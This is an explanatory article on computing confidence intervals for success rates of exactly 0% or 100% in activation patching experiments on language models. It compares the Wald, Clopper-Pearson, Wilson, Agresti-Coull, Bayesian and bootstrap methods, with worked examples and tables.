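# Confidence intervals for accuracies of exactly 0% or 100% in activation patching experiments

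## What do a patching experiment and a confidence interval each measure?

Researchers use activation patching to find out which internal parts of a neural network affect its output. They run the network on one input, save some of the numbers it computes along the way, and write those numbers into a second run on a different input. If the output of the second run changes, the overwritten numbers affected it. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to explain what neural networks do in terms of their components. Much of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

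Researchers usually repeat the procedure on many pairs of inputs and report a success rate, the share of trials in which the patched model gave the answer they had predicted. Sometimes that rate is exactly 0% or 100%, a boundary result. Readers then need to know how much they can infer about untested cases from, say, a perfect score on 50 trials. Statisticians answer this with a confidence interval, a range computed from the data, but the common methods for computing one give very different intervals for boundary results.

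### One patching trial

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then updates. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. The vectors at one position, from the first layer to the last, form the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, from which the next token is chosen.

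Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, explain patching to non-experts with two prompts about landmarks. One trial takes three passes through the model:

1. Run the donor prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activation at one chosen layer and token position. The model answers "Paris".
2. Run the recipient prompt, "The Colosseum is in", without any change. The model answers "Rome".
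3. Run the recipient prompt again. At the chosen layer and position, overwrite the activation with the saved one and let the later layers carry on from there.
4. Read the answer of this patched run.
5. Score the trial 1 if the answer is the predicted one, here "Paris", and 0 if it is anything else.

Papers also call the donor run the "source" run, and the recipient run the "base", "target" or "destination" run.

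Papers use different criteria for success in the last step. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026), a trial succeeds whenever the logit of the predicted answer exceeds the logit of the original one. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, set a stricter condition. Their prompts contain a rule ("if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat"), eight worked examples and a number to classify. They copy the residual-stream vector at the last token from a donor prompt and count a flip from one animal to the other only if the two words together hold at least 0.30 of the probability, so a patch that only disrupts the output doesn't count as a success. At one middle layer of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, the experiment produced both boundary results, to two decimals. Patches from donors with a number on the other side of the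 threshold flipped the answer at a rate of 1.00, while patches from donors whose number stayed above 5 but whose rule had the two animals swapped flipped it at a rate of 0.00.

A score of 1 or 0 discards the size of the effect. Suppose *dog* leads *cat* by 4 logits in the recipient run and trails by 4 in the donor run. A patch that leaves *dog* ahead by 0.1 scores 0, and one that leaves it behind by 0.1 scores 1, although both moved the difference about halfway. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend continuous measures for exploring a model, but they think yes-or-no scores are better for confirming a hypothesis. A continuous measure can be mistaken for a success rate when it is given as a percentage. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, report that copying the output of one early attention layer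 closed 53% of the gap between a run that failed to assemble a word from its fragments and a run that succeeded. Because that 53% is a share of the gap rather than a share of trials, the binomial methods below do not apply to it.

Most studies also discard some pairs before scoring. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* keeps only pairs in which the model answers correctly before any patch. This filter retained 90–98% of pairs on two tasks and 57–77% on a harder task about comparing numbers. The success rate therefore applies only to prompts that the model already answers correctly.

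### Two directions of copying

In the landmark example, the model answers both prompts correctly. Many experiments instead pair a run that shows the behaviour of interest with a run in which it breaks down, and the direction of copying then affects what the experiment tests. Copying an activation from the working run into the failing one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, given everything else in the failing run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. Copying from the failing run into the working one, which they call noising, tests whether the working run depends on the activation.

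Their example of two small circuits shows how much the results of repairing and damaging a component can differ. In the first circuit, component C produces the right output only if both A and B are intact. Repairing A alone in a failing run does nothing, because B is still broken, while damaging A alone in a working run breaks the output. In the second circuit, C needs only one of the two. Repairing A restores the output every time, and damaging A has no effect, because B is enough. A would therefore score 100% when repaired and 0% when damaged in the second circuit, and both scores would be correct.

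Trained models show such gaps too. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, collected true and false completions of the same prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small open model, and patched between them in both directions, with 24 trials for each layer. Patching corrected a false completion in at most 33.3% of trials but corrupted a true one in up to 87.5%. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result about ablation, which removes a component's contribution instead of replacing it. Without further assumptions, a copied component's ability to flip the answer does not bound how much the model would lose without that component.

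### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention is a patch that tests an algorithm the researcher has written down beforehand, though some authors use the term for activation patching in general. The written algorithm predicts an exact output for every pair of inputs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the sum at a certain location, and then adds z. Suppose the recipient input is (1, 2, 3) and the donor input is (4, 5, 6), and the researcher copies the activation at that location from the donor run into the recipient run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The unpatched runs give 6 and 15, so an accidental match is less likely than in an experiment with only two possible answers.

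Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such patches that give the predicted output. The formal definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) averages over every combination of inputs, and at 100% the algorithm counts as a perfect abstraction of the network. Testing every combination is sometimes feasible. A toy network in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) has only 16 ordered pairs of inputs. The adding network has 1,000 possible inputs and so a million ordered pairs, but a researcher could still run them all. Nobody can run every prompt that a language model might receive, so experimenters test a sample, and the accuracy they report is an estimate.

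### Greedy decoding

Chance can also enter a trial at its last step, when the model uses its probabilities to choose a token. In sampling, the model draws the token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is by dividing every logit by a number T before the model converts the logits to probabilities. With two candidate tokens whose logits are 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being drawn at T = 1, 81% at T = 0.7 and 99.995% at T = 0.1. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, also known as temperature 0, in which the model always takes the token with the highest logit.

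A repeated trial returns the same answer under greedy decoding. The weights, prompt and copied activation are the same, so the logits and the highest-scoring token are too, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Longer answers also repeat, since each new token depends only on the text so far. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) used greedy decoding for patched answers of up to 4,096 tokens and reported the fraction of 215 cases that each patch restored. In Akarlar's data, the logits before the first token were identical in every run of a prompt, but random sampling at temperature 0.7 produced at least two true and at least two false completions out of 20 for 27 of 61 prompts.

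A researcher who runs the same greedy trial 100 times therefore gets the same result each time. The number of trials has to be the number of different cases, and any remaining uncertainty in the success rate comes mainly from which cases the researcher picked.

### The binomial model

Suppose that the patch on the adding network gives the predicted sum on 970,000 of the million pairs. The true success rate, p, is 0.97, but the researcher does not know this. She draws n = 50 pairs at random, runs one trial on each, and counts x successes. Her estimate of p is the observed rate, x/n. The binomial model gives the probability of every count she might get:

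P(X = k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials succeed. The formula reduces to p^n when all n trials succeed and to (1 − p)^n when none do. With p = 0.97 and n = 50, p^n is about 0.22, so more than one researcher in five would report a perfect score for a patch that fails on 30,000 pairs.

The formula assumes that every trial has the same probability of success and that the trials are independent. Random draws from a large population meet both conditions, but trials in patching studies often don't. Akarlar ran 24 trials per layer, three on each of eight prompts. The reported 95% interval for the 33.3% correction rate, 18.0% to 53.3%, is calculated as if all 24 trials were independent, so it understates the uncertainty if trials on the same prompt tend to agree. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P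 values, confidence intervals, and power*, describe another assumption that is easy to overlook, that nobody chose to present the result because of how it came out. The binomial model describes a layer chosen in advance, but 33.3% is the highest rate among 28 layers, and the highest observed rate tends to exceed that layer's true rate.

### Confidence intervals and coverage

A confidence interval procedure is a rule that turns the count x and the number of trials n into a range, from a lower limit L(x) to an upper limit U(x). Its coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the range contains the true value. For the binomial model one can work it out exactly, by adding up the probabilities of all the counts whose range contains p:

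coverage(p) = sum of P(X = x) over every x for which L(x) ≤ p ≤ U(x)

A 95% interval comes from a procedure designed to have 95% coverage. If 1,000 researchers each drew 50 fresh pairs and applied the same procedure, about 950 of their intervals should contain p. The statistician Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, insisted that coverage is a property of the long sequence of intervals. Greenland and colleagues add that the coverage holds only if the assumptions behind the calculation are true.

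p is a fixed number, as *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* explains, and only the interval in the definition is random. Once the limits are printed, nothing random remains, so many people are mistaken when they read "93% to 100%" as a 95% chance that p lies between those two numbers. Boundary results make the error easy to see, because the range depends only on x and n. Everyone who observes 50 of 50 and uses the same procedure prints the same range, so the share of them who are right is either 100% or 0%, not 95%. Suppose the range is 93% to 100%. If p is 0.97, about 218 of the 1,000 researchers will print it, and all of them will be right. If p is 0.92, about 15 will print it, and all of them will be wrong.

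*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* attributes the mistake to confusing what a researcher knows before seeing the data with what she knows afterwards. Training does not seem to prevent it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread misunderstandings of statistical results in every group, including researchers and teachers of statistical methods. It is safer to read the interval as the set of values of p that are reasonably compatible with the data, provided that the binomial model describes how the data arose.

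### How often, and why

A success rate and its confidence interval estimate how often an intervention works on cases like those tested. Researchers who run patching experiments usually also want to know why it works. Explaining that requires a mechanism claim, a statement about how the model computes its output, such as which component carries which information. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that such a claim concerns the computation in the unmodified model, whereas a patching trial observes a modified one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the same distinction using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing an activation makes the model refuse, the researcher may conclude that this intervention changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not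 that she has found the refusal mechanism. The activation might, for instance, only pass on a signal that an earlier component produced, a possibility that Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, raise about activation patching in general.

The two questions had different answers in the dog-and-cat experiments. Thavarasa and Sukumar looked for a general "router", a part of the activation that links the model's classification of the number to the right answer word. They trained a small subspace of the activation to do this, and swapping it between runs gave the predicted answer on all 32 test items in each of three models. When they repeated the training on one model with more data and 100 test items, the rate was 98–99%, so the patch does work nearly always for this pair of words. They then applied the original subspaces to the same kind of rule with *fox* and *owl* as the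 answers, and the flip rate was at most 1.3%. The subspaces were therefore specific to the words *dog* and *cat*. Thavarasa and Sukumar write that without the second test, they would have taken the perfect score as confirmation of a router that was spurious in all three models.

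## What do the standard formulas return for 0 of n and n of n?

Thavarasa and Sukumar's perfect score on the dog-and-cat rule came from 32 test items. For 32 of 32, the formula in most introductory textbooks gives a 95% confidence interval of 100% to 100%, while two other common formulas both give about 89% to 100%. All three use only the number of successes and the number of trials, so the disagreement comes from the formulas.

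Results of 0 of n and n of n can both be treated as 0 events in n trials, where the event is the outcome that never occurred. The event is a success if the result is 0 of 50 and a failure if it is 50 of 50. In either case, the researcher wants an upper limit U for the event's true rate p. For 50 of 50, the interval for the success rate then runs from 1 − U to 1.

### The Wald interval

The Wald interval takes the observed rate, p̂ = x/n, and extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. The standard error measures how far observed rates typically fall from the true rate in repeated samples. Its exact value is √(p(1 − p)/n), but nobody knows p, so the formula uses p̂ in its place:

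p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

With 0 of n successes, p̂ is 0, the product under the root is 0, and the interval is [0, 0]. With n of n successes, it is [1, 1]. The interval has zero width whether there were 3 trials or 3,000. *Interval Estimators for a Binomial Proportion* (Pires and Amado, 2008), which compares twenty methods, remarks that an applied statistician will be reluctant to present such an interval.

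Suppose that a patch fails on 1% of prompts and a researcher tests 100 of them. The probability that she sees no failures is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In that case, the standard formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which misses the true rate. The interval also excludes 1% when she sees six or more failures, but that happens only about once in 2,000 experiments. The 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

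*Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2023) reports the coverage of the Wald interval at low event rates. At a true rate of 1% and 24 trials, the coverage is 21.4%. The chance of seeing at least one event in 24 trials is 1 − 0.99^24, also 21.4%, so samples without events account for nearly all of the shortfall. At a rate of 0.1% and about 600 trials, the coverage is 45.2%. It reaches 95.2% at a rate of 1% with about 2,400 trials, but a sample of that size would contain no events only about 3 times in 100 billion, so the interval works in a setting where boundary results almost never occur.

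*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) points out that, for any fixed number of trials, the coverage falls to zero as the true rate approaches 0 or 1. It also finds that intervals can miss the true rate even when the sample contains events. At a true rate of 0.5%, the coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one event, which make up about 15% of samples. Their upper limit is about 2.96/n, and the 592nd trial moves it from just above the true rate to just below it.

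A common textbook rule allows the Wald interval only if the sample contains at least five events and five non-events. Results of 0 of n and n of n never meet this condition, so the rule leaves researchers without an interval to report.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval and the rule of three

Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method uses the binomial model directly instead of a standard error. For each candidate value of p, it calculates the probability of a count at or below the observed one and the probability of a count at or above it. The interval contains every value of p for which both probabilities are at least 2.5%.

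With 0 events, a count as high as the observed one is certain, so no candidate is too low and the lower limit is 0. The probability of a count as low as 0 is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this probability is exactly 2.5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.025, so U = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For n = 50, 0.025^(1/50) is 0.9289, so the upper limit for 0 of 50 successes is 7.11%. For 50 of 50, the interval runs from 92.89% to 100%. A pocket calculator is enough for these two cases, but the limits for counts between 0 and n need numerical computation.

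A researcher who wants only an upper limit can use the whole 5% on that side. She then solves (1 − U)^n = 0.05, which gives 5.82% for n = 50. This one-sided bound has a well-known approximation. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n · ln(1 − U) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

For small U, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so U is close to 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The same steps with 0.025 give about 3.69/n for the two-sided interval.

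*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explained the rule of three to doctors. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits one of its examples. In it, a standard contrast agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a report on a new agent describes 167 patients with no reactions. By the rule of three, the new agent's reaction rate could still be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the rate for the old agent. The report is also weak evidence that the new agent is safer, because the old agent would cause no reactions in 78% of samples of 167.

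The approximation 3/n is always slightly too high. It gives 30% for 10 trials and 6% for 50, where the exact one-sided bounds are 25.9% and 5.82%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. Richard Browne, in a letter printed in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, offers 3/(n + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact bound for three or more trials. Neither shortcut saves much work if you have a calculator, but 3/n is easy to apply while reading a paper.

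### The Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals

The Wald formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which fails at 0% and 100%. Wilson's method, from 1927, calculates it from each candidate value of p and includes the candidate in the interval if the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. This works at 0% and 100% because a candidate of 5%, for example, implies some variation between samples even if the observed sample shows none.

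With z = 1.96 and an observed rate of 0, the condition for keeping a candidate is

p ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides and dividing by p leaves n · p ≤ z²(1 − p), and solving for p gives the upper limit:

U = z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/(n + 3.84)

For 0 of 50, Wilson's upper limit is 7.13%, almost the same as the Clopper-Pearson limit, although Wilson's formula uses a normal approximation and Clopper-Pearson uses the exact binomial probability. Some patching studies already report Wilson intervals. Akarlar's range of 18.0% to 53.3% for a correction rate of 33.3% in 24 trials matches Wilson's formula. If none of the 24 patches at a layer had worked, the formula would have given 0% to 13.8%.

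Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than “Exact” for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, wanted a simpler interval for elementary courses. They noticed that the midpoint of Wilson's 95% interval is close to (x + 2)/(n + 4), the success rate after adding four imaginary trials to the data, two successes and two failures. They propose adding those four trials and then applying the Wald formula. The general version adds z²/2 successes and z²/2 failures, which is 1.92 of each at the 95% level. With the general version, the adjusted rate after 0 of 50 is 1.92/53.84, or 3.57%, and its standard error is 2.53%. The upper limit is 3.57% + 1.96 · 2.53%, or about 8.5%. The lower limit is negative, so the researcher replaces it with 0.

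### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the researcher believes about p before the experiment. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, from which the researcher can calculate the probability that p lies in a certain range. A confidence interval doesn't give such a probability, but the reliability of the Bayesian one depends on how well the prior was chosen.

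The usual priors for a rate belong to the beta family. A Beta(a, b) prior is roughly equivalent to having already seen a events and b non-events. After 0 events in n trials, the posterior is Beta(a, b + n). The uniform prior, with a = b = 1, treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under this prior, the posterior probability that p exceeds U is (1 − U)^(n + 1), which is the expression from the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound with n + 1 in place of n. The 95% upper limit is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), or 5.70% for n = 50.

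The Jeffreys prior sets a and b to 1/2, which puts much of the probability close to 0 and close to 1. A run without events removes almost all of the probability near 1, and the posterior concentrates near 0, so the upper limit is lower than under a uniform prior. After 0 of 50, the two-sided Jeffreys interval has an upper limit of 4.88%, with 2.5% of the posterior probability above it. Leaving another 2.5% below the interval would put the lower limit at about 0.001%, but Brown and colleagues set it to 0 because otherwise the coverage would fall to zero for very small true rates.

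Both priors strongly influence the result at the boundary, although they are called noninformative because they are supposed to have little influence. With one-sided 95% limits, 0 of 50 gives 5.70% under the uniform prior and 3.75% under the Jeffreys prior. Winkler and colleagues applied Beta(a, a) priors to the 167 patients and found that the upper limit was 1.8% at a = 1 and approached the Wald limit of 0 as a shrank. They conclude that researchers should use a prior based on real knowledge. In their example, a prior centred on the old agent's known risk lowers the limit to 0.11%. Researchers who patch a component for the first time seldom have comparable earlier results, and readers who doubt their prior will also doubt the limit.

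### The limits side by side

The table gives the upper limit for p after 0 events, at the 95% level. The intervals are two-sided unless noted otherwise. For n of n successes, subtracting the entry from 100% gives the lower limit for the success rate. The last column shows what each formula approaches as n grows.

| Method | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | Large n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
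| Wald | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.5% | 30.8% | 7.11% | 3.62% | 0.368% | 3.69/n |
| Clopper-Pearson, one-sided | 95.0% | 25.9% | 5.82% | 2.95% | 0.299% | 3.00/n |
| Rule of three, one-sided | 300% | 30.0% | 6.00% | 3.00% | 0.300% | 3/n |
| Wilson | 79.3% | 27.8% | 7.13% | 3.70% | 0.383% | 3.84/n |
| Agresti-Coull | 83.3% | 32.1% | 8.52% | 4.44% | 0.462% | 4.64/n |
| Jeffreys | 85.3% | 21.7% | 4.88% | 2.47% | 0.251% | 2.51/n |
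| Uniform prior, one-sided | 77.6% | 23.8% | 5.70% | 2.92% | 0.299% | 3.00/n |

For 0 of n and n of n, every method except the Wald interval gives a limit whose distance from the observed rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so doubling n roughly halves it. For success rates in the middle of the scale, the interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many trials. Results at 0% or 100% are therefore comparatively precise. Wilson's interval is about 7 percentage points wide for 0 of 50 and about 27 points wide for 25 of 50.

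If one of the 50 trials had succeeded, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit would rise from 7.1% to 10.6%, and the Wald upper limit from 0% to 5.9%. A slightly different success criterion, such as a probability threshold of 0.30 instead of 0.25, can change whether a trial counts as a success.

### One-sided and two-sided limits

A two-sided 95% interval normally allows a 2.5% chance of error for true rates above the interval and 2.5% for true rates below it. After 0 events, the lower limit is 0, so no true rate can lie below the interval. According to GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a guide to the statistics program Prism, the "95%" interval then gives 97.5% confidence.

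Whether the one-sided limit is right for a boundary result depends on what the researcher would have done with other results, because coverage is a property of the whole procedure. Suppose she uses the one-sided 5% limit if she sees no failures and the ordinary two-sided interval if she sees some. With 50 trials and a true failure rate just above 5.82%, she sees no failures in 5% of samples and reports an upper limit that is too low. In another 2.5% of samples, she sees seven or more failures and the lower limit of her interval is too high, so her coverage is 92.5%.

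The one-sided limit keeps its 95% coverage if the researcher decides before the experiment to report an upper limit whatever the count. That is reasonable when the only question is how often a patch might fail. A study that compares many layers, some with success rates of 40% and some with 100%, needs two-sided intervals for most of them and should use them for the layers at 100% too. The researcher needs to say which kind she used, because "95% upper limit" could mean 5.8% or 7.1% for the same 50 trials.

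### Guaranteed or average coverage

Statisticians have long disagreed about which of these intervals to recommend. Each interval's coverage varies with the true rate, because the count must be a whole number. Clopper-Pearson coverage never falls below 95%, but it is well above 95% for most true rates. Wilson coverage is close to 95% on average but falls below it for some rates. For 50 trials, Agresti and Coull found that coverage averaged over all true rates from 0 to 1 was 96.9% for Clopper-Pearson, 95.2% for Wilson and 90.1% for Wald.

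They prefer good average coverage, and so do Brown and colleagues, who call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". Several statisticians disagreed in comments that the journal printed with their article. George Casella objected to any interval that does not maintain its stated confidence. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is better than too little, and that other exact methods give the same guarantee with shorter intervals. Brown and colleagues replied that most statistical models are only approximately true, so a guarantee derived from one is also approximate, and that the extra coverage requires wider intervals.

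*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) defends the exact interval because the binomial model, unlike most models, often describes the data accurately. This argument holds for a random draw from a large set of prompts. It is weaker for patching experiments that run several trials on each prompt, because dependence between trials can lower the coverage below 95% whichever formula the researcher uses.

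Clopper-Pearson and Wilson give almost the same interval when the observed accuracy is 0% or 100%. For 0 of 50, their upper limits are 7.11% and 7.13%, so Clopper-Pearson, which guarantees coverage, gives the slightly shorter interval. Switching from a two-sided to a one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit lowers the upper limit by 1.3 percentage points, more than fifty times the difference between the two methods. The methods differ noticeably only in very small samples, such as 0 of 10, where the upper limits are 30.8% for Clopper-Pearson and 27.8% for Wilson.

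Wilson's interval can have low coverage when the true rate is near 0, but the misses come from samples with at least one event. With 100 trials and a true rate just below 0.18%, coverage falls to about 84%. About 84% of samples have no events, and their interval contains the true rate. In the rest, the lower limit is above the true rate. The low coverage is therefore no reason to doubt the interval for a 0-of-100 result.

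The Jeffreys interval can be too short when the count is 0 or n. For 0 of 50, its upper limit is 4.88%. If the true rate is just above that limit, 0 of 50 occurs in 8.2% of samples, and the interval misses the true rate in all of them. The corresponding figure for Clopper-Pearson and Wilson is 2.5%. Brown and colleagues therefore also propose a modified Jeffreys interval, which replaces the upper limit after 0 events with the Clopper-Pearson limit, 1 − 0.025^(1/n). Pires and Amado make the same substitution in eight of the other methods they compare. Supporters of average coverage thus sometimes use the exact limit when the count is 0 or n.

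The Agresti-Coull interval is an outlier after 0 of 50, with an upper limit of 8.5%, 1.4 points above Wilson's. If the true rate were 8.5%, a sample of 50 would contain no events only 1.2% of the time, so the approximate interval is more conservative here than the exact one. Brown and colleagues recommend the Agresti-Coull interval for samples of 40 or more because it is simple and usually close to Wilson's. In their comment on that article, Agresti and Coull themselves prefer Wilson's interval for statistical practice and keep their own for teaching.

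The mid-P interval is a compromise that follows the Clopper-Pearson method but counts only half the probability of the observed result. After 0 events, the equation for the upper limit U becomes ½ · (1 − U)^n = 0.025, or (1 − U)^n = 0.05. The two-sided 95% mid-P limit is therefore identical to the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson limit, which is 5.82% for 50 trials. Agresti and Coull consider the method reasonable, especially for rates that may be very close to 0 or 1, and found an average coverage of 95.5% with 50 trials. Unlike Clopper-Pearson, it does not guarantee at least 95% coverage for every true rate.

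### What the upper limit depends on

All the binomial intervals above depend on the data only through the count x and the number of trials n. When the count is 0, the upper limit for a given method therefore depends only on n and the confidence level. A researcher who plans 50 trials can calculate before running them that the interval will be 0% to 7.1% if no events occur. Raising the confidence level to 99% would change it to 0% to 10.1%.

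The interval is uninformative in the sense that any reader can calculate it from the two numbers in "0 of 50". Two patches that both succeed in 50 of 50 trials receive the same interval, even if one reverses the model's preference by 8 logits every time and the other by 0.1. The interval is also the same whether the prompts concern landmarks or arithmetic, and whether they are varied or nearly identical. These differences may greatly affect the result on the next prompt, but the formula does not include them.

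The interval also cannot distinguish between low failure rates. A sample of 50 trials will contain no failures 100% of the time if the patch never fails, 95% of the time if it fails on 0.1% of prompts, and 61% of the time if it fails on 1%, so the result is compatible with all three rates. The lower limit of 0 is not evidence that the patch never fails, because every sample without failures has that lower limit, even a sample of one trial.

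The upper limit is informative because the experiment could have produced failures. If a patch failed on 20% of prompts, a random sample of 50 would contain no failures only about once in 70,000 experiments, so seeing none is strong evidence against a rate that high. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the two-sided Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 0.37%, and a reader needn't worry about a 1% failure rate as long as new prompts come from the same population.

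The upper limit on an error rate should not be used as an estimate of that rate. Winkler and colleagues became interested in zero counts when the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The test had previously given about 13,000 correct negative results and no false positives, so the rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. Treating that limit as the actual rate gives a probability of only about 2% that the child has the disorder, while treating the observed rate of 0 as the actual rate makes the disorder certain. Using a prior based on expert advice, Winkler and colleagues got 5%. The upper limit seems cautious as a description of the test, but using it in this calculation makes the disease seem less likely.

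The ceiling also applies only to the population the trials came from. For the 32 successes on the dog-and-cat rule, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the success rate is 89.1% to 100%. The near-total failure with *fox* and *owl* does not contradict that interval, because the 32 items were sampled only from dog-and-cat prompts.

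## Why does the bootstrap return an interval of zero width?

The binomial formulas apply only to success rates. For averages, differences and ratios, researchers often use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data. It needs no formula for the standard error, so the same code works for almost any statistic. Many researchers use it for success rates too, but for 0 of n or n of n it gives an interval of zero width, as the Wald formula does.

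### Resampling five trials

The simplest version is the percentile bootstrap. To apply it to the success rate of n trials, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Write the results as a list of 0s and 1s.
2. Draw n results from the list at random, with replacement, so that some results can appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the success rate of this resample. The result is one replicate.
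4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
5. Sort the replicates and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits of the 95% interval.

Suppose 2 of 5 patches worked, so the list is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. One resample might be 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and the next 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. About 8% of resamples contain no successes and about 1% contain only successes. The 2.5th percentile of the replicates is 0% and the 97.5th is 80%, so the interval is wide, as expected with five trials.

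If 0 of 5 patches worked, the results are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Every resample of them is also five zeros, so every replicate has an accuracy of 0%. Both percentiles are then 0%, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Using more replicates doesn't widen it, because that only reduces random error from resampling, and here there is none. Running more trials doesn't widen it either if they all fail.

*On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2019) shows that, for yes-or-no data, resampling is equivalent to drawing new counts from a binomial distribution whose success rate is the observed rate. After 0 of 5 successes, the bootstrap therefore simulates a patch with a true success rate of exactly 0, so every resample has 0 successes and the interval has zero width. The Wald formula fails for the same reason. The paper calculates the bootstrap interval's coverage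 exactly instead of simulating it, and shows that for any number of trials and any confidence level, coverage falls to zero as the true rate approaches 0 or 1.

The zero width results from scoring each trial as 0 or 1, so it need not affect other measurements from the same trials. If a patch flips the answer on all 50 prompts, the changes in the logits will still differ between prompts, and a bootstrap interval for their average will have some width.

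### Corrected versions of the bootstrap

Statisticians have developed several improvements on the percentile method. The best known is the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa. It keeps the same replicates but replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with adjusted ones, which depend on two numbers calculated from the data:

z₀ = Φ⁻¹(share of replicates below the observed value)

a = Σdᵢ³ / (6 · (Σdᵢ²)^(3/2))

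The first number corrects for bias. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so a share of 50% gives 0 and 97.5% gives 1.96. The second number, the acceleration, corrects for skewness. To find it, the researcher leaves out each trial in turn and recalculates the success rate. dᵢ is the average of these rates minus the rate without trial i.

Neither the bias correction nor the acceleration has a finite value when 0 of 5 trials succeed. No replicate lies below the observed rate of 0, so the share below it is 0, and the bias correction is Φ⁻¹(0), which is minus infinity. Leaving out any trial still gives a rate of 0, so every dᵢ is 0 and the acceleration is 0 divided by 0. Substituting default values for both would still give an adjusted interval of [0, 0], because every replicate is 0 and therefore so is every percentile.

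BCa also has trouble close to the boundary, where many replicates equal the observed value. The standard formula uses the share of replicates below the observed rate, which is about 36% after 1 success in 50 and about 26% after 49. Because these results are mirror images, the two shares would add up to 100% if there were no ties. They add up to only about 63% because the formula ignores the 37% of replicates that are ties. As a result, the interval for the success rate does not match the interval for the failure rate from the same data. Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021), in *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion*, found the standard BCa interval highly biased for this kind of data. They reduced the bias by accounting for ties, but the modified interval still did not control errors as well as the mid-P interval.

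Another version, the studentized bootstrap, divides each replicate's deviation from the observed rate by the standard error from that resample. If a resample contains only zeros, its standard error is 0 and the division fails. Gillibert and colleagues could not compute this interval for samples with four or fewer events, or four or fewer non-events, and used the Clopper-Pearson interval instead.

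### One event in 50 trials

A single event gives the percentile interval some width, but the interval is still too narrow. If 1 of 50 observations is an event, a resample can contain it several times or not at all. About 36% of resamples contain no events, 37% contain one, 19% contain two and 6% contain three. The 97.5th percentile is three events, so the interval runs from 0% to 6%.

That upper limit is lower than the two-sided Clopper-Pearson limit of 7.1% for 0 of 50, even though that sample has fewer events. The Clopper-Pearson limit for 1 of 50 is 10.6%. If the true rate were just above 6%, about 19% of samples would contain zero events or one event, and the percentile interval would lie below the true rate in all of them. A 95% interval should make this error in about 2.5% of samples.

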